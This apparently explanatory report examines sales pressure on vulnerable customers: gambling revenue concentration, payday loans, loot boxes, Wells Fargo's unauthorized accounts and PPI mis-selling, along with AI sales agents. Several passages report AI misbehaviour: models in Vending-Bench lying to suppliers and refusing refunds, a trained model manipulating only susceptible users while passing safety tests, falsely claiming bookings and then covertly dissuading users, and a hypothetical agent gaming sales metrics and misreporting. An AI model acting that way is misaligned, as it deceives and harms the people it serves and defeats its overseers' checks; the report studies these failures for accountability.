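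Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares an operator to a relatively trusted employer. Claude should follow instructions that plausibly have a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one, and may decline to reveal its system prompt. Operators may restrict Claude's help but may not turn it against users. Whatever the system prompt contains, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so they can look elsewhere, and refuse to break consumer protection law. It should also refuse to manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency or by exploiting their emotions.

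Under these rules, a Claude model should reject the second meal-kit script. The airline voucher case is less clear. Promoting vouchers is ordinary business, and the constitution lets an assistant choose what to emphasize, but telling a customer that being short of money is a reason to accept $150 instead of $420 plainly works against her. A fourth offer that is truthful and polite is harder to classify, because no sentence in it is manipulative by itself.

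Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. OpenAI had already published its Model Spec when it released GPT-4.1-mini, which followed hidden goals about as readily as the open-source models did. Jiang and colleagues tested no Claude models, but in Vending-Bench several Claude models lied to suppliers and refused refunds despite Anthropic's principles. An operator that dislikes a developer's rules can also switch to running an open-source model itself.

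### The merchant's reply

Businesses can object that this holds a salesperson to the standard for a neutral adviser, when nobody expects a shoe shop clerk to recommend the shop across the street. Tannenbaum (2026) develops this argument in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, saying that a general assistant such as ChatGPT should help people compare options and leave them free to buy nothing. The job of a merchant's own agent is instead to find out what the customer needs, answer objections and propose a next step. Tannenbaum still wants the agent to respect the customer's limits, say when nothing in the catalog fits, and offer only what the merchant can deliver.

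Tannenbaum works for a company affiliated with an AI sales product, and his evidence for the approach is thin. In a pilot with five invented shopping scenarios, a model with sales instructions proposed a concrete next step in all five, while a general assistant did so in two. The sales model identified the right product in three, no more often than the general assistant, and the replies sometimes contained offers the merchant had not authorized.

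The argument is still good for an agent that openly represents the shop and tells the truth. Customers know how to allow for a salesperson's enthusiasm, and many want help deciding. A ban on all sales goals would also stop an assistant from mentioning a product the customer would be glad to find.

The airline's customer knew she was talking to the airline, but she had no way of knowing that the same model would have recommended the refund if the airline had left one sentence out of its instructions. Disclosure would have to include the assistant's goal, in words such as "I'm the airline's sales assistant, and I've been asked to offer vouchers first." Operators have a reason to avoid saying this. Tannenbaum cites research in which people were willing to pay less for products recommended by an AI than for those recommended by a human when the AI's profit motive was explicit.

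A fully disclosed sales agent could still use a customer's debt or anxiety to close the sale. Disclosure helps customers who can walk away and compare prices, but does much less for those too frightened or short of money to wait. For them, the more important safeguard is a rule that the agent may use what they reveal to find something suitable, but never to pressure them into buying.

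## Gambling, payday loans and games: revenue from vulnerable customers

Online gambling sites, payday lenders and video game companies earn much of their revenue from a small share of their customers. Some of these customers are rich or enthusiastic, but others are vulnerable, meaning that circumstances such as debt or addiction make them more likely to be harmed. Sellers therefore have a reason to concentrate on their heaviest users, whether or not they know which of them are in trouble.

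### How much online gambling revenue comes from a few accounts

The most detailed figures come from Britain. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, analyzed 139,152 accounts at seven operators over the year to June 2019. These operators had 85.5% of the British online betting market and 37.5% of online gaming, which covers slots, casino games and bingo. The researchers ranked the accounts by total stakes and calculated each group's share of the operators' net revenue (stakes minus winnings).

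| Product | Top 1% of accounts | Top 5% | Top 20% | Yearly stakes needed to enter the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gambling | 37.4% | 66.9% | 89.2% | £70,200 |
| Betting | 36.4% | 66.7% | 89.0% | £30,500 |
| Slots | 40.7% | 69.9% | 90.4% | £89,400 |
| Virtual casino games | 59.8% | 81.7% | 93.7% | £65,700 |
| Bingo | 34.2% | 61.4% | 82.8% | £3,400 |

The bottom half of accounts supplied about 0.5% of revenue. Many businesses also depend on their best customers, but less heavily. Across 339 American companies, the top 20% of customers provided 67% of sales on average.

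Stakes are much larger than losses because gamblers bet their winnings again. The operators kept 8.7% of betting stakes and 4.2% of gaming stakes. A typical customer in the top 1% therefore lost a few thousand pounds over the year, compared with a median household disposable income of £29,400.

Ranking accounts by losses can attribute more than 100% of revenue to some customers. If one customer loses £100 and another wins £20, the operator earns £80, and the first customer has supplied 125% of it. Ranking by stakes keeps heavy gamblers who had a lucky year in the top group, where they belong because the operator can expect to win from them later.

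Account records are more reliable than surveys because gamblers remember their losses badly. Forrest and McHale describe a test in which 514 customers of an Australian betting site reported their results for the previous 30 days, and only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, a study of Norwegian accounts, notes that surveys probably miss many heavy gamblers, and that the heavy gamblers they do reach tend to underestimate their losses. Paid online panels can instead attract too many people with gambling problems. Account records also have gaps. The British data cover only what each person gambled through one account, and they don't show who had a gambling problem.

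### Heavy gamblers and gamblers in trouble

Researchers need surveys to estimate how much revenue comes from people with gambling problems. Most surveys use a questionnaire such as the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which includes questions about chasing losses and borrowing to gamble. A score of 8 or more indicates problem gambling. In 2025, 2.4% of adults in Great Britain scored that high, according to the Gambling Commission, the British regulator.

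*Gambling consumption and harm*, a 2023 review, describes a Finnish survey of online and offline gambling. People with gambling problems were 2.8% of gamblers and accounted for 18.8% of spending, while the 4.2% who spent the most accounted for half of all spending. Only 29% of these heaviest spenders had a gambling problem, and 46% of people with a gambling problem were among the heaviest spenders. A rule that treated every heavy spender as having a gambling problem would therefore be wrong about most of them and miss more than half of the people it was meant to help.

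Wealth does not fully explain heavy losses either. In *Patterns of Play Technical Report 2*, an earlier report on the same British accounts, Forrest and McHale (2022) found that 24.0% of customers who lost more than £2,000 lived in the most deprived fifth of neighborhoods, slightly above those areas' 22.6% share of all customers. They warn that these figures do not show individual incomes, because rich people can live in poor neighborhoods. But in a follow-up survey, people with larger losses were more likely to remember having trouble managing their money.

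*Gambling among indebted individuals* used bank records to examine people who were in debt and had gambled in the past year. Half of them deposited no more than about €2,000 over the year, while the top 5% lost an average of €77,422 each. The study shows that some of the gambling operators' most lucrative customers could not afford their losses. Gambling may have caused many of the debts, so operators did not necessarily seek out people who already owed money.

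### VIP schemes and the limits on gambling

Operators have long given heavy gamblers special treatment. A VIP scheme may offer them a personal account manager, free bets and tickets to sports events. The manager may call with a bonus when a customer stops playing. One British operator took 83% of its deposits from the 2% of customers in its VIP scheme, according to figures the Guardian published in 2020. Since October 2020, operators in Britain have had to check that customers can afford their gambling and show no signs of harm before making them VIPs.

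Operators can also encourage people who bet on sports to try slots and casino games. According to Forrest and McHale, customers who did both held a quarter of the accounts but supplied 55% of revenue. They brought in £602 each on average, compared with £135 for customers who only bet on sports, and were about four times as likely to lose more than £2,000. Some of this difference reflects the kind of person who does both, but it still gives operators a reason to offer free spins to sports bettors. British rules have prohibited promotions that combine sports betting with slots or casino games since January 2026.

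Britain also limits the games themselves. An online slot spin must last at least 2.5 seconds, and since spring 2025 customers can stake at most £5 a spin, or £2 if they are under 25. Someone playing at full speed and at the £5 limit can still bet £120 a minute. If the operator keeps 4.2% of that, the expected loss is about £300 an hour.

Checks on what customers can afford are more contentious. Since February 2025, operators have had to run a light check for financial vulnerability once a customer's net deposits exceed £150 in 30 days, according to the law firm Wiggin. The government also proposed detailed checks on customers who lose £1,000 in a day or £2,000 in 90 days. In July 2026 the Gambling Commission decided to introduce these checks in stages, using data that spare most customers from sending in documents.

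The threshold in the first stage is much higher than originally proposed. Wiggin's *Financial risk assessments to be introduced in stages* reports that, for most of the operators involved, a net deposit of £5,000 within 24 hours will trigger an assessment. Fewer than 0.5% of customers exceed that amount. A typical customer in the top 1% of British accounts lost a few thousand pounds in a year and would probably never trigger an assessment. The law firm Harris Hagan adds that the start date had not been settled, and that the regulator will not at first punish operators for failing to act on an assessment.

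Heffron, who works on gambling harm at the charity Money and Mental Health, considers even a threshold of £3,000 over 90 days too high, because many people who gamble less than £1,000 a month are probably being harmed. The industry mainly worries that intrusive checks will drive customers to unlicensed sites, which do no checks. Lower thresholds would affect far more people. *A quarter would trigger the UK’s gambling financial risk check, study finds* (Spears, 2026) describes an analysis of bank data from more than 243,000 gamblers, in which about one in four would have triggered a check. This group accounted for most of the spending. The analysis presumably used much lower thresholds than the first stage.

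Some countries have set firm limits instead. Forrest and McHale mention that Germany limits deposits for online sports betting to €1,000 a month across all licensed operators. A gambler there cannot avoid the limit by opening a second account with another licensed operator, but could still use an unlicensed site.

### Payday loans that follow earlier payday loans

A payday loan is a small, expensive loan that falls due on the borrower's next payday. A borrower who cannot repay it may pay the fee again to extend it, which is called a rollover. Another may repay it but soon borrow again. Suppose someone borrows $300 for two weeks at a fee of $45. If they need ten such loans in a row, they pay $450 in fees and still have to repay the original $300.

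The standard American figures are now old. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, studied more than 12 million payday loans made by shops in 30 states in 2011 and 2012. CFPB's *Data Point* (2014) reports that more than 80% of the loans were rolled over or followed by another within 14 days. The cooling-off periods that some states require between loans reduced same-day renewals, but KPMG's *CFPB Data Point Report* (2014) notes that they made almost no difference to renewals within 14 days, so borrowers in those states mostly waited a little longer to borrow again.

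The 80% figure counts loans, and one person in difficulty takes out many, so far fewer than 80% of borrowers get stuck in long runs of debt. According to Goodwin Procter's *CFPB releases report on payday lending*, 15% of new loans led to a sequence of ten or more. Out of 100 new loans, those 15 would produce at least 150 loans, and such sequences contained about half of all the loans in the study. As each loan carries a fee, they probably produced around half of the fees too. According to the CFPB, more than 80% of borrowers who rolled over a loan owed at least as much on the last loan in the sequence as on the first.

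Lenders reply that their customers have few other ways to borrow. Someone who needs $300 to repair a car may lose their job without it, and a bounced check or an unpaid electricity bill can cost more than the loan. Research gives this defense some support:

- Jonathan Zinman found in 2010 that after Oregon capped interest rates, former payday borrowers there turned to overdrafts and late payment of bills, and were more likely than borrowers in neighboring Washington to say that their finances had worsened.
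- Adair Morse's *Payday Lenders: Heroes or Villains?* (2011) found that after natural disasters in California, fewer people lost their homes in areas with payday lenders.
- Brian Melzer's *The Real Costs of Credit Access* (2011) found the opposite in ordinary times. Households with easier access to payday loans had more trouble paying their rent, mortgage and utility bills.

These findings are compatible if a payday loan helps in a single emergency but does harm when borrowing becomes a habit. Borrowers often know they are likely to borrow again. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Joshua Kim and colleagues surveyed customers of an Indiana lender, who on average thought they had a 70% chance of borrowing again within eight weeks. The actual figure was 74%, and less experienced borrowers underestimated their chances the most. The researchers' model suggests that a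 ban would leave borrowers worse off on average, while limits on repeat borrowing might help them. This is a reasonable case for allowing payday loans, but it does little to defend lenders that depend on customers taking out many loans in a row.

Since 2014, payday lenders in the UK have been able to roll over a loan only twice. Since January 2015, they have been able to charge no more than 0.8% of the loan per day, with a £15 limit on default fees, and total interest and fees cannot exceed the amount borrowed. Once a £300 loan has brought in £300 in charges, further delay earns the lender nothing, so this limit removes much of the reason for keeping a borrower in debt. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, found in 2017 that the price caps were saving borrowers about £150 million a year. It found no evidence that people who were refused loans were more likely to use illegal lenders.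 Lenders now also have a general duty to avoid causing foreseeable harm.

American rules on payday lending still depend mostly on the state. About twenty states have interest caps low enough to keep payday lenders out. In 2017 the CFPB adopted a rule that would have made lenders check whether borrowers could afford to repay, but it withdrew that part in 2020. The remaining part mainly stops lenders from repeatedly trying to take money from an empty bank account, and in March 2025 the agency announced that it would not prioritize enforcing it.

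### Loot boxes and in-game currencies

Many video games are free to play and earn money from optional purchases. One of these is the loot box, which a player pays to open without knowing what is inside. Game companies rarely share account data, so most estimates of who buys loot boxes come from surveys.

*Secondary analysis of loot box data* (2021) combined several surveys with 7,767 buyers in total. The top 5%, who each spent more than $100 a month, accounted for half of the spending. Among the 5,933 buyers who gave their earnings, spending had almost no correlation with income (0.02) but a moderate one with problem-gambling scores (0.34). The near-zero correlation with income suggests that most heavy spenders were not wealthy fans.

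*Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, a smaller survey, found that people with gambling problems spent an average of $38.24 on loot boxes in a month, compared with $11.14 for those without. They accounted for about 35% of the spending in the survey. But they made up 18% of the respondents, several times their share of the British population, so the 35% is a poor estimate of their share of a typical game's revenue.

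Loot box spending and problem gambling could be linked because loot boxes lead people into gambling, because they attract people who already gamble too much, or because such people overspend on everything in a game. Two studies count against the last explanation. *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2018) surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that problem gambling had a much weaker link with other in-game purchases. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* used a natural experiment, the removal of loot boxes from *Heroes of the Storm*, and found that people with gambling problems then spent significantly less in the game, though the result did not hold in every statistical check. Harm is harder to establish than spending, since *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing* found almost identical wellbeing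 among players who bought loot boxes and those who did not.

Children are vulnerable for other reasons, including their limited grasp of prices. PsyPost's *Free to play video games carry heavy financial costs* describes a study in which the 10% of adolescents who spent the most accounted for 61.4% of the group's in-game spending, averaging just over €1,000 a year each. The FTC has brought two large cases about games popular with children.

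The first concerned *Fortnite*, whose developer, Epic Games, agreed in December 2022 to pay $245 million in refunds. The FTC alleged that the game's confusing button layout led players to incur charges when they were trying to wake it from sleep mode or look at an item. For years, children could also use a stored card to buy the game's currency without a parent's approval, and Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies.

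The second concerned *Genshin Impact*, which sells loot boxes that give players a chance to win rare characters. Players bought one currency with real money, exchanged it for a second, and exchanged that for a third, which they used to open the boxes. As a result, few players could have said how many dollars one attempt cost. The FTC also alleged that the company misled players about their odds. In January 2025 the company agreed to pay $20 million, to stop selling loot boxes to children under 16 without parental consent, and to disclose odds and exchange rates. It must also let players buy loot boxes directly with real money.

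Neither settlement limits what an adult can spend. Belgium has treated paid loot boxes as illegal gambling since 2018, but the researcher Leon Xiao later found that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there still sold them.

### Why an optimizer drifts toward the heaviest users

Suppose a business has 1,000 customers. Of these, 950 spend £10 a month each and 50 spend £190 each, so both groups bring in £9,500. Getting the heavy spenders to spend 20% more adds £1,900, while getting everyone else to spend 10% more adds only £950. That is £38 for each heavy spender and £1 for each of the others, so a phone call that costs £5 is worth making only to the heavy spenders.

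An agent that maximizes revenue may even accept losing ordinary customers. If a new bonus makes the heavy group spend 20% more but annoys 100 ordinary customers into leaving, revenue still rises by £900. An agent that judged A/B tests only by revenue would adopt the bonus.

The business never needed to know who the 50 people were. If they resembled the heaviest spenders in the Finnish survey, about 15 of them would have a gambling problem. Those 15 might also respond most strongly to a bonus, because difficulty stopping is part of a gambling problem. Software that learned from past responses would then contact them first, without any data on addiction. Forbidding it to use information about health or debt would not be enough to prevent this, because ordinary records contain clues. Forrest and McHale cite research that identified betting on sports after midnight as a marker of problem gambling.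 An operator could use the same clue to protect these customers, but a revenue target gives an agent no reason to do so.

### Language models that manipulated only susceptible users

An optimizer can be drawn to susceptible people even when they are worth no more to it than anyone else. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations, other language models rated its replies as a user might, and training made the kinds of reply that earned good ratings more likely.

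In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most gave good ratings for sound advice, but a minority gave them for being encouraged to give in, and background notes hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice. This got it the most good ratings, since treating everyone alike would have displeased one group or the other. Unlike the assistants that used customers' distress to push an operator's product, this model had not been told to push anything.

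Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy did not reveal the problem. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored about the same on them as the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when the examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

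Filtering the training data worked better but could also backfire. In another scenario, a booking tool failed and the model learned to tell users it had booked their tickets. Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model began to talk users out of the trip, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. This behaviour is harder to catch because each remark could pass as helpful.

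Williams and colleagues used simulated users and decided in advance what those users would reward. The experiment therefore shows what training can produce when some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real customers do so. Ratings also differ from revenue, though a gambler who makes another deposit after every bonus gives an agent much the same signal. An owner who looked only at average satisfaction would have thought the chatbot was successful. The researchers found the targeting by presenting the same user to the model twice, once as independent and once as easily led, and comparing its replies.

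## Wells Fargo: sales quotas and accounts nobody asked for

Harmful selling can also arise without anyone ordering it. Between 2002 and 2016, employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, opened millions of accounts and other products without customers' permission, mainly to meet sales goals. Most of the tactics described so far were lawful or arguably lawful, but many of these employees' actions were crimes. In its February 2020 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Department of Justice, the bank admitted that staff had forged signatures, falsified records and misused customers' identities.

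### Eight products per household

Cross-selling means selling more products to existing customers, such as a credit card to someone who already has a checking account. It can suit both sides, since the customer deals with one bank and has less reason to leave. Wells Fargo took the strategy from Norwest, a bank it merged with in 1998. Norwest called its program "GR-8", after its target of eight products per household. Wells Fargo never reached that target, and its average at the end of 2013 was 6.16. It published this average regularly and told investors that cross-selling was the "cornerstone" of its business. Some executives' pay depended partly on it.

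The Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, raised its sales goals almost every year until 2013. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by Wells Fargo's independent directors found that managers called these goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. The division passed the goals down to branches and individual bankers, and daily reports ranked regions and districts.

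In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine sales a day could earn a bonus of $250 a quarter, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. These bonuses came to at most about a dollar per sale, which is little reward for risking a job. Dismissed employees mentioned pressure far more often than bonuses. Some managers phoned branches several times a day. In Los Angeles, district managers in costume formed two lines, and colleagues ran between them to a whiteboard to report their sales. Many employees believed they would lose their jobs if they missed their goals. Witnesses said this sometimes happened, though the inquiry did not establish how often.

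Unwanted accounts also made the next year's goal harder to meet. Suppose a branch sells 1,000 products, of which customers want only 800. If the goal rises by 10% and customers still want 800, staff must make 300 unwanted sales instead of 200, an increase of 50%.

### How branch staff met the quotas

The mildest method was to sell people things they agreed to but did not need. During an annual January campaign, bankers listed friends and relatives as prospects. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21. Other staff told customers that a debit card came with their account, or persuaded them to open a second checking account they would never use.

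Some staff went further and opened accounts without involving the customer at all. A banker could use the personal details they already had access to and forge the signature. To catch useless accounts, the bank tracked whether customers put money into them and gave employees credit for some products only after they had been activated or used, but employees found ways around these checks too.

| What the bank measured | What it was supposed to indicate | How some staff met it |
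|---|---|---|
| Products sold | Customers' needs | Opened duplicate or unauthorized accounts |
| New accounts with money in them | Whether customers wanted the account | Moved in the customer's money, or their own |
| Online banking profiles | Use of online banking | Created a PIN for an unauthorized debit card, which let them open a profile |
| Bill-payment accounts with at least one payment | Use of the service | Asked customers to make a token payment |
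| Customer survey scores | Good service | Replaced phone numbers so the survey could not reach the customer |

The second method was called simulated funding. In one case, a new account needed $100 before the banker got credit for it. Staff transferred the money from the customer's existing account, which could leave that account short and lead to an overdraft fee.

While customers chose their own products, the number they held was a reasonable sign of a good relationship, because satisfied customers tend to bring more of their business to one bank. Once staff had to raise that number, opening an account was much easier than earning a customer's loyalty. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target.

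Investors saw only the average number of products, which rose by 0.11 in 2013, and the bank announced a record. According to the Department of Justice, 0.04 of that 0.11 came from adding a money-transfer service to the count, and the rest came from products that customers had not used for at least a year. Executives later developed a version that counted only active products but never published it, partly because they feared that investors would ask about past sales practices.

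The directors' consultants calculated that removing all the empty and potentially unauthorized accounts identified by PwC, an accounting firm the bank had hired earlier, would have lowered the average number of products per household by at most 0.04. The Department of Justice found that as many as a tenth of the products had gone unused in the previous year, which would come to about 0.6 per household. The figures seem to differ because the consultants left out debit cards and bill-payment accounts, which could sit unused for up to four years before the bank closed them. Some of these were unauthorized, and others were simply unwanted.

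### Small fees and large penalties

The first count, published in September 2016, found about 2.1 million potentially unauthorized accounts. Fortune (2016) reports that roughly 1.5 million were deposit accounts and 565,000 were credit cards. In August 2017, a review of a longer period, 2009 to 2016, raised the total to as many as 3.5 million. Both counts relied on patterns in account records, so they probably include some accounts that customers wanted.

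The accounts earned the bank very little, far less than it paid in penalties. According to the CFPB's consent order (2016), about 85,000 of the deposit accounts incurred around $2 million in fees, or some $24 each. The other 1.4 million or so brought in no fees. These figures exclude other harm, such as damage to customers' credit ratings.

| Date | Who acted | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Two federal regulators and Los Angeles | $185 million in penalties |
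| By April 2017 | The bank's board | More than $180 million in pay withheld or taken back from executives |
| February 2018 | Federal Reserve | A cap on the bank's assets at their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion |
| January 2020 | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | A $17.5 million fine and a lifetime ban from banking for John Stumpf, the former chief executive |
| February 2020 | Department of Justice and Securities and Exchange Commission | A $3 billion settlement |
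| 2023 | OCC and a federal court | A $17 million fine, a ban from banking and three years' probation for Carrie Tolstedt, the former head of the Community Bank |
| June 2025 | Federal Reserve | Removal of the asset cap |

The first penalty consisted of $100 million for the CFPB, $35 million for the OCC and $50 million for Los Angeles (CFPB, 2016). The total is more than 90 times the fees on the deposit accounts. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, $500 million of the 2020 settlement was for investors. The asset cap, which the Federal Reserve imposed after this and other consumer abuses, stopped the bank from growing for more than seven years.

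Most of Wells Fargo's false accounts brought in no money, unlike Amazon's sign-up pages and the fees StubHub revealed late in a purchase, and low-quality accounts cost the bank money to run. Senior managers tolerated these accounts because they feared stricter rules would also reduce good sales. Several witnesses said that Matthew Raphaelson, who oversaw the sales goals, thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one.

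### What executives knew

The bank had warnings by 2002, when it removed several employees at a Colorado branch where almost everyone had manipulated sales figures. In August 2004 an internal investigator reported that such cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. He concluded that staff felt unable to meet their goals without cheating, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals. Two other banks had changed their incentive programs and then dismissed far fewer people for this kind of misconduct. The report went to the chief auditor and several other managers, but the inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed it further up.

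Tolstedt understood the danger in principle, writing in a 2004 email to Stumpf that a bank relying on one metric was asking for "low value, unfunded bad cross sell". But she later resisted changing the sales model, even when nearly all of her senior regional managers objected to the goals. In 2012 a colleague explained that Tolstedt was pursuing an unattainable plan because she was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric".

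By late 2013 Stumpf knew that the Community Bank was firing about 1,000 people a year for sales misconduct, around 1% of its workforce. He concluded that the other 99% were behaving properly. Raphaelson found it "mind boggling" that the figure was so low. Stumpf wrote "This is not systemic" to a colleague in May 2015, after Los Angeles had sued the bank.

The 1% figure covered only employees who were caught, and a new group was caught every year. Between January 2011 and March 2016, the bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations. The Department of Justice says the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation between 2011 and 2016, and that almost all who were dismissed or resigned worked in branches.

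Other departments saw parts of the problem. Auditors rated the controls "Effective" because the bank was finding and dismissing offenders. Lawyers focused on the cost of lawsuits by former employees, which was small. Until 2015, managers generally believed that the practices did not harm customers, counting only fees and other financial losses as harm.

### Why the board heard so little

The Community Bank's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, was responsible for raising concerns but reported to Tolstedt, whose results were in question. When a regional manager discussed sales pressure with the bank's chief risk officer in 2012, Tolstedt told her to stop.

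Management first told the board that sales practices were a significant risk in early 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* had reported on them. A year later it lowered the rating from high to medium. In May 2015 the board's Risk Committee asked for the total number of dismissals. A draft presentation contained the 1% figure, but managers and lawyers deleted it during a phone call. None of the participants the inquiry interviewed remembered why. Emails suggest that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, had called the number unreliable. The head of internal investigations had defended his data, which showed 1,229 departures in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. The committee heard of 230 dismissals instead, and several directors thought the problem was mainly in southern California. They learned of the 5,300 dismissals only from the settlement in September 2016.

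This account comes from directors who had a stake in it. The California State Assembly notes that the four who led the inquiry included the chair of the Risk Committee. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) adds that a firm advising shareholders had recommended voting against all four, and that the report came out two weeks before the vote. Bloxham (*Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, 2017) thought the report had failed to find the root causes. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, on her lawyers' advice.

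The Department of Justice also concluded that the division's leaders had given the board misleading assurances, but it relied partly on evidence from the directors' inquiry. Papers for the board's audit committee had mentioned sales misconduct since at least 2002, though usually among many other kinds of employee wrongdoing, so directors could have asked for totals well before 2015.

### Were a few bad employees to blame?

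Branches faced higher daily sales targets during the January campaign than in other months. From 2008 on, customers put money into a smaller share of the accounts opened in January than in an average month. This comparison is a rough test of whether the sales goals or dishonest individuals caused the problem. Employees did not become less honest every January, so the campaign is the more likely reason for the difference.

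Staff turnover also suggests that the sales goals, rather than a few bad recruits, caused the misconduct. At least 30% of the division's employees left in every 12-month period from 2011 to 2015. Dismissing bad recruits should have reduced the problem over time, but misconduct allegations rose from 288 in one quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. Allegations fell as the bank eased its goals, but this is weaker evidence because the bank was also monitoring staff more closely by then.

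The sales goals put everyone under pressure, but individuals, especially middle managers, made a large difference to how staff responded. California and Arizona had far more suspected simulated funding per employee than other states. The head of the Arizona region took it from last place to first in the sales rankings within two years, and several witnesses said she did so partly through intense pressure. Tolstedt presented her as a model, and other regional leaders went to study her methods. A bank that promotes people for sales will tend to promote some of those who press hardest or cheat, much as an A/B test can pick the page with the false countdown.

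### How far the comparison with an AI agent goes

An AI agent with a sales target could fail in a similar way, since an easy way to meet the target might not help the customer. Adding more measures would not necessarily solve this, because the agent could learn to satisfy those too. An owner who relied on the agent's own reports would be in the same position as the directors who relied on Tolstedt.

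Bank employees had rent to pay and feared losing their jobs, which is an important difference from software agents. But models in the vending machine simulation lied without any threat of dismissal, so removing that fear would not eliminate the problem.

The bank also had thousands of employees who made separate decisions. Many never opened a false account, and some complained. In 2011, for example, staff dismissed from one Californian branch for manipulating sales referrals wrote to Stumpf that their managers had condoned it and that it was happening across the Community Bank. If every branch used copies of one AI model, the same misconduct could appear in all of them at once, with no honest colleague to report it. But the owner could test a single copy and correct them all.

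Wells Fargo dropped its product sales goals in October 2016. The bank now emails customers shortly after an account is opened to confirm that they authorized it. The owner of an AI sales agent could do the same, but the agent must not be able to edit customers' contact details. At Wells Fargo, some employees had entered their own email addresses in place of the customer's.

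## Payment protection insurance in the UK: mass mis-selling and repayment

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's loan payments if illness, an accident or unemployment stops them from earning. It can be worth having, especially for someone with a mortgage and few savings. But British lenders also sold it to huge numbers of people who did not need it, did not know they had it or could never have made a claim. This was mis-selling, which means selling a product that does not suit the customer or that the seller has described wrongly. By April 2021, firms had refunded more than £38.3 billion.

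Unlike Wells Fargo's unauthorized accounts, which earned the bank almost nothing, PPI was highly profitable. Lenders therefore had little commercial reason to stop selling it until they had to repay customers.

### Selling insurance with the loan

In 2007, customers bought nearly 95% of PPI policies at the same time as a loan, credit card or mortgage, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2009). People applying for a loan mainly want to know whether the lender will approve it, and some fear that turning down the insurance will count against them. Some lenders quoted a monthly payment that already included PPI or ticked the box for it in advance, so many of their sales relied on the default effect.

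Policies commonly excluded people who were self-employed or retired, or who already had the illness that later kept them off work. Lenders sold PPI to many of these people anyway. The Financial Conduct Authority's page *PPI complaints* says that the insurance helped some customers, but that many others didn't really need it and that sellers often took an unfair amount of commission.

### What a single-premium policy really cost

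With a single-premium policy, the customer paid for several years of cover at once. The lender added the price to the loan and charged interest on it.

Mrs Plevin, whose case later reached the Supreme Court, bought such a policy in 2006 after answering a leaflet from a credit broker. She borrowed £34,000 from Paragon over ten years, and five years of PPI from Norwich Union cost £5,780, according to Blake Morgan's *Supreme Court hands down judgment in PPI mis-selling case*. CMS Law-Now's *Hearing the lion’s roar* (2014) reports that commission for the lender and the broker made up 71.8% of the premium. Nobody told her how large the commission was. The table assumes that the loan had an annual percentage rate (APR) of 10% and ran for its full term.

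| Part of the cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Commission | £4,150 |
| Left for the insurer | £1,630 |
| Loan interest on the premium | £3,220 |
| Total repaid for the insurance | £9,000 |

She would have repaid this at a modest-sounding £75 a month for ten years, but the cover lasted only five, so each month of cover cost £150. When the cover ended, she would still have owed about £3,570 of the premium. Paying the same £5,780 in monthly installments over five years, without interest, would have cost £96 a month.

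The insurer had to cover claims, expenses and its own profit from £1,630. On policies with this much commission, the insurer would have lost money if claims averaged more than 28% of premiums, or 18% of everything customers repaid, including interest.

### Why cheaper insurers could not compete

The Competition Commission, which investigated markets until 2014, provisionally found that lenders were overcharging PPI customers by more than £1.4 billion a year (Alcock, 2008, *Borrowers overcharged £1.4bn a year for loan insurance*). Customers paid about £3.9 billion in premiums in 2007, so the overcharge was more than a third of the total.

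A rival insurer could have offered the same cover for much less, but had no good way to reach borrowers before they signed. The Competition Commission's *PPI — Final Report* (2009) explains that many customers did not know they could buy PPI elsewhere, and few compared prices or switched. The Commission called this the lender's "point-of-sale" advantage. Single-premium policies strengthened it because their refund terms discouraged customers from switching.

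Lenders did compete on loan rates, so some of the PPI profits may have paid for cheaper loans, as parking fees paid for cheaper rooms in the hotel example. That would have helped borrowers who turned down the insurance at the expense of those who bought it.

The Commission decided to ban single-premium policies and to stop lenders from selling PPI within seven days of a loan. Customers could still buy it on their own initiative after 24 hours. The delay gave them time to compare prices, and by then they had the loan and no longer needed to please the lender.

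### From the first complaint to the banks' defeat

The charity Citizens Advice made a "super-complaint" about PPI in September 2005, using a procedure that lets consumer groups ask a regulator to examine a whole market. CMS's *Criticism of the payment protection insurance market* describes the charity's report, which drew on evidence from January 2004 to April 2005. The Office of Fair Trading studied the market and referred it to the Competition Commission in February 2007.

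Meanwhile, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, fined individual firms. Life Insurance International gives the examples of GE Capital Bank, fined £610,000 in 2007, and HFC Bank, fined £1.085 million in 2008. It put the market at about £5 billion of premiums a year, which means customers paid the equivalent of both fines about every three hours. Fines of this size gave other lenders little reason to give up a profitable product.

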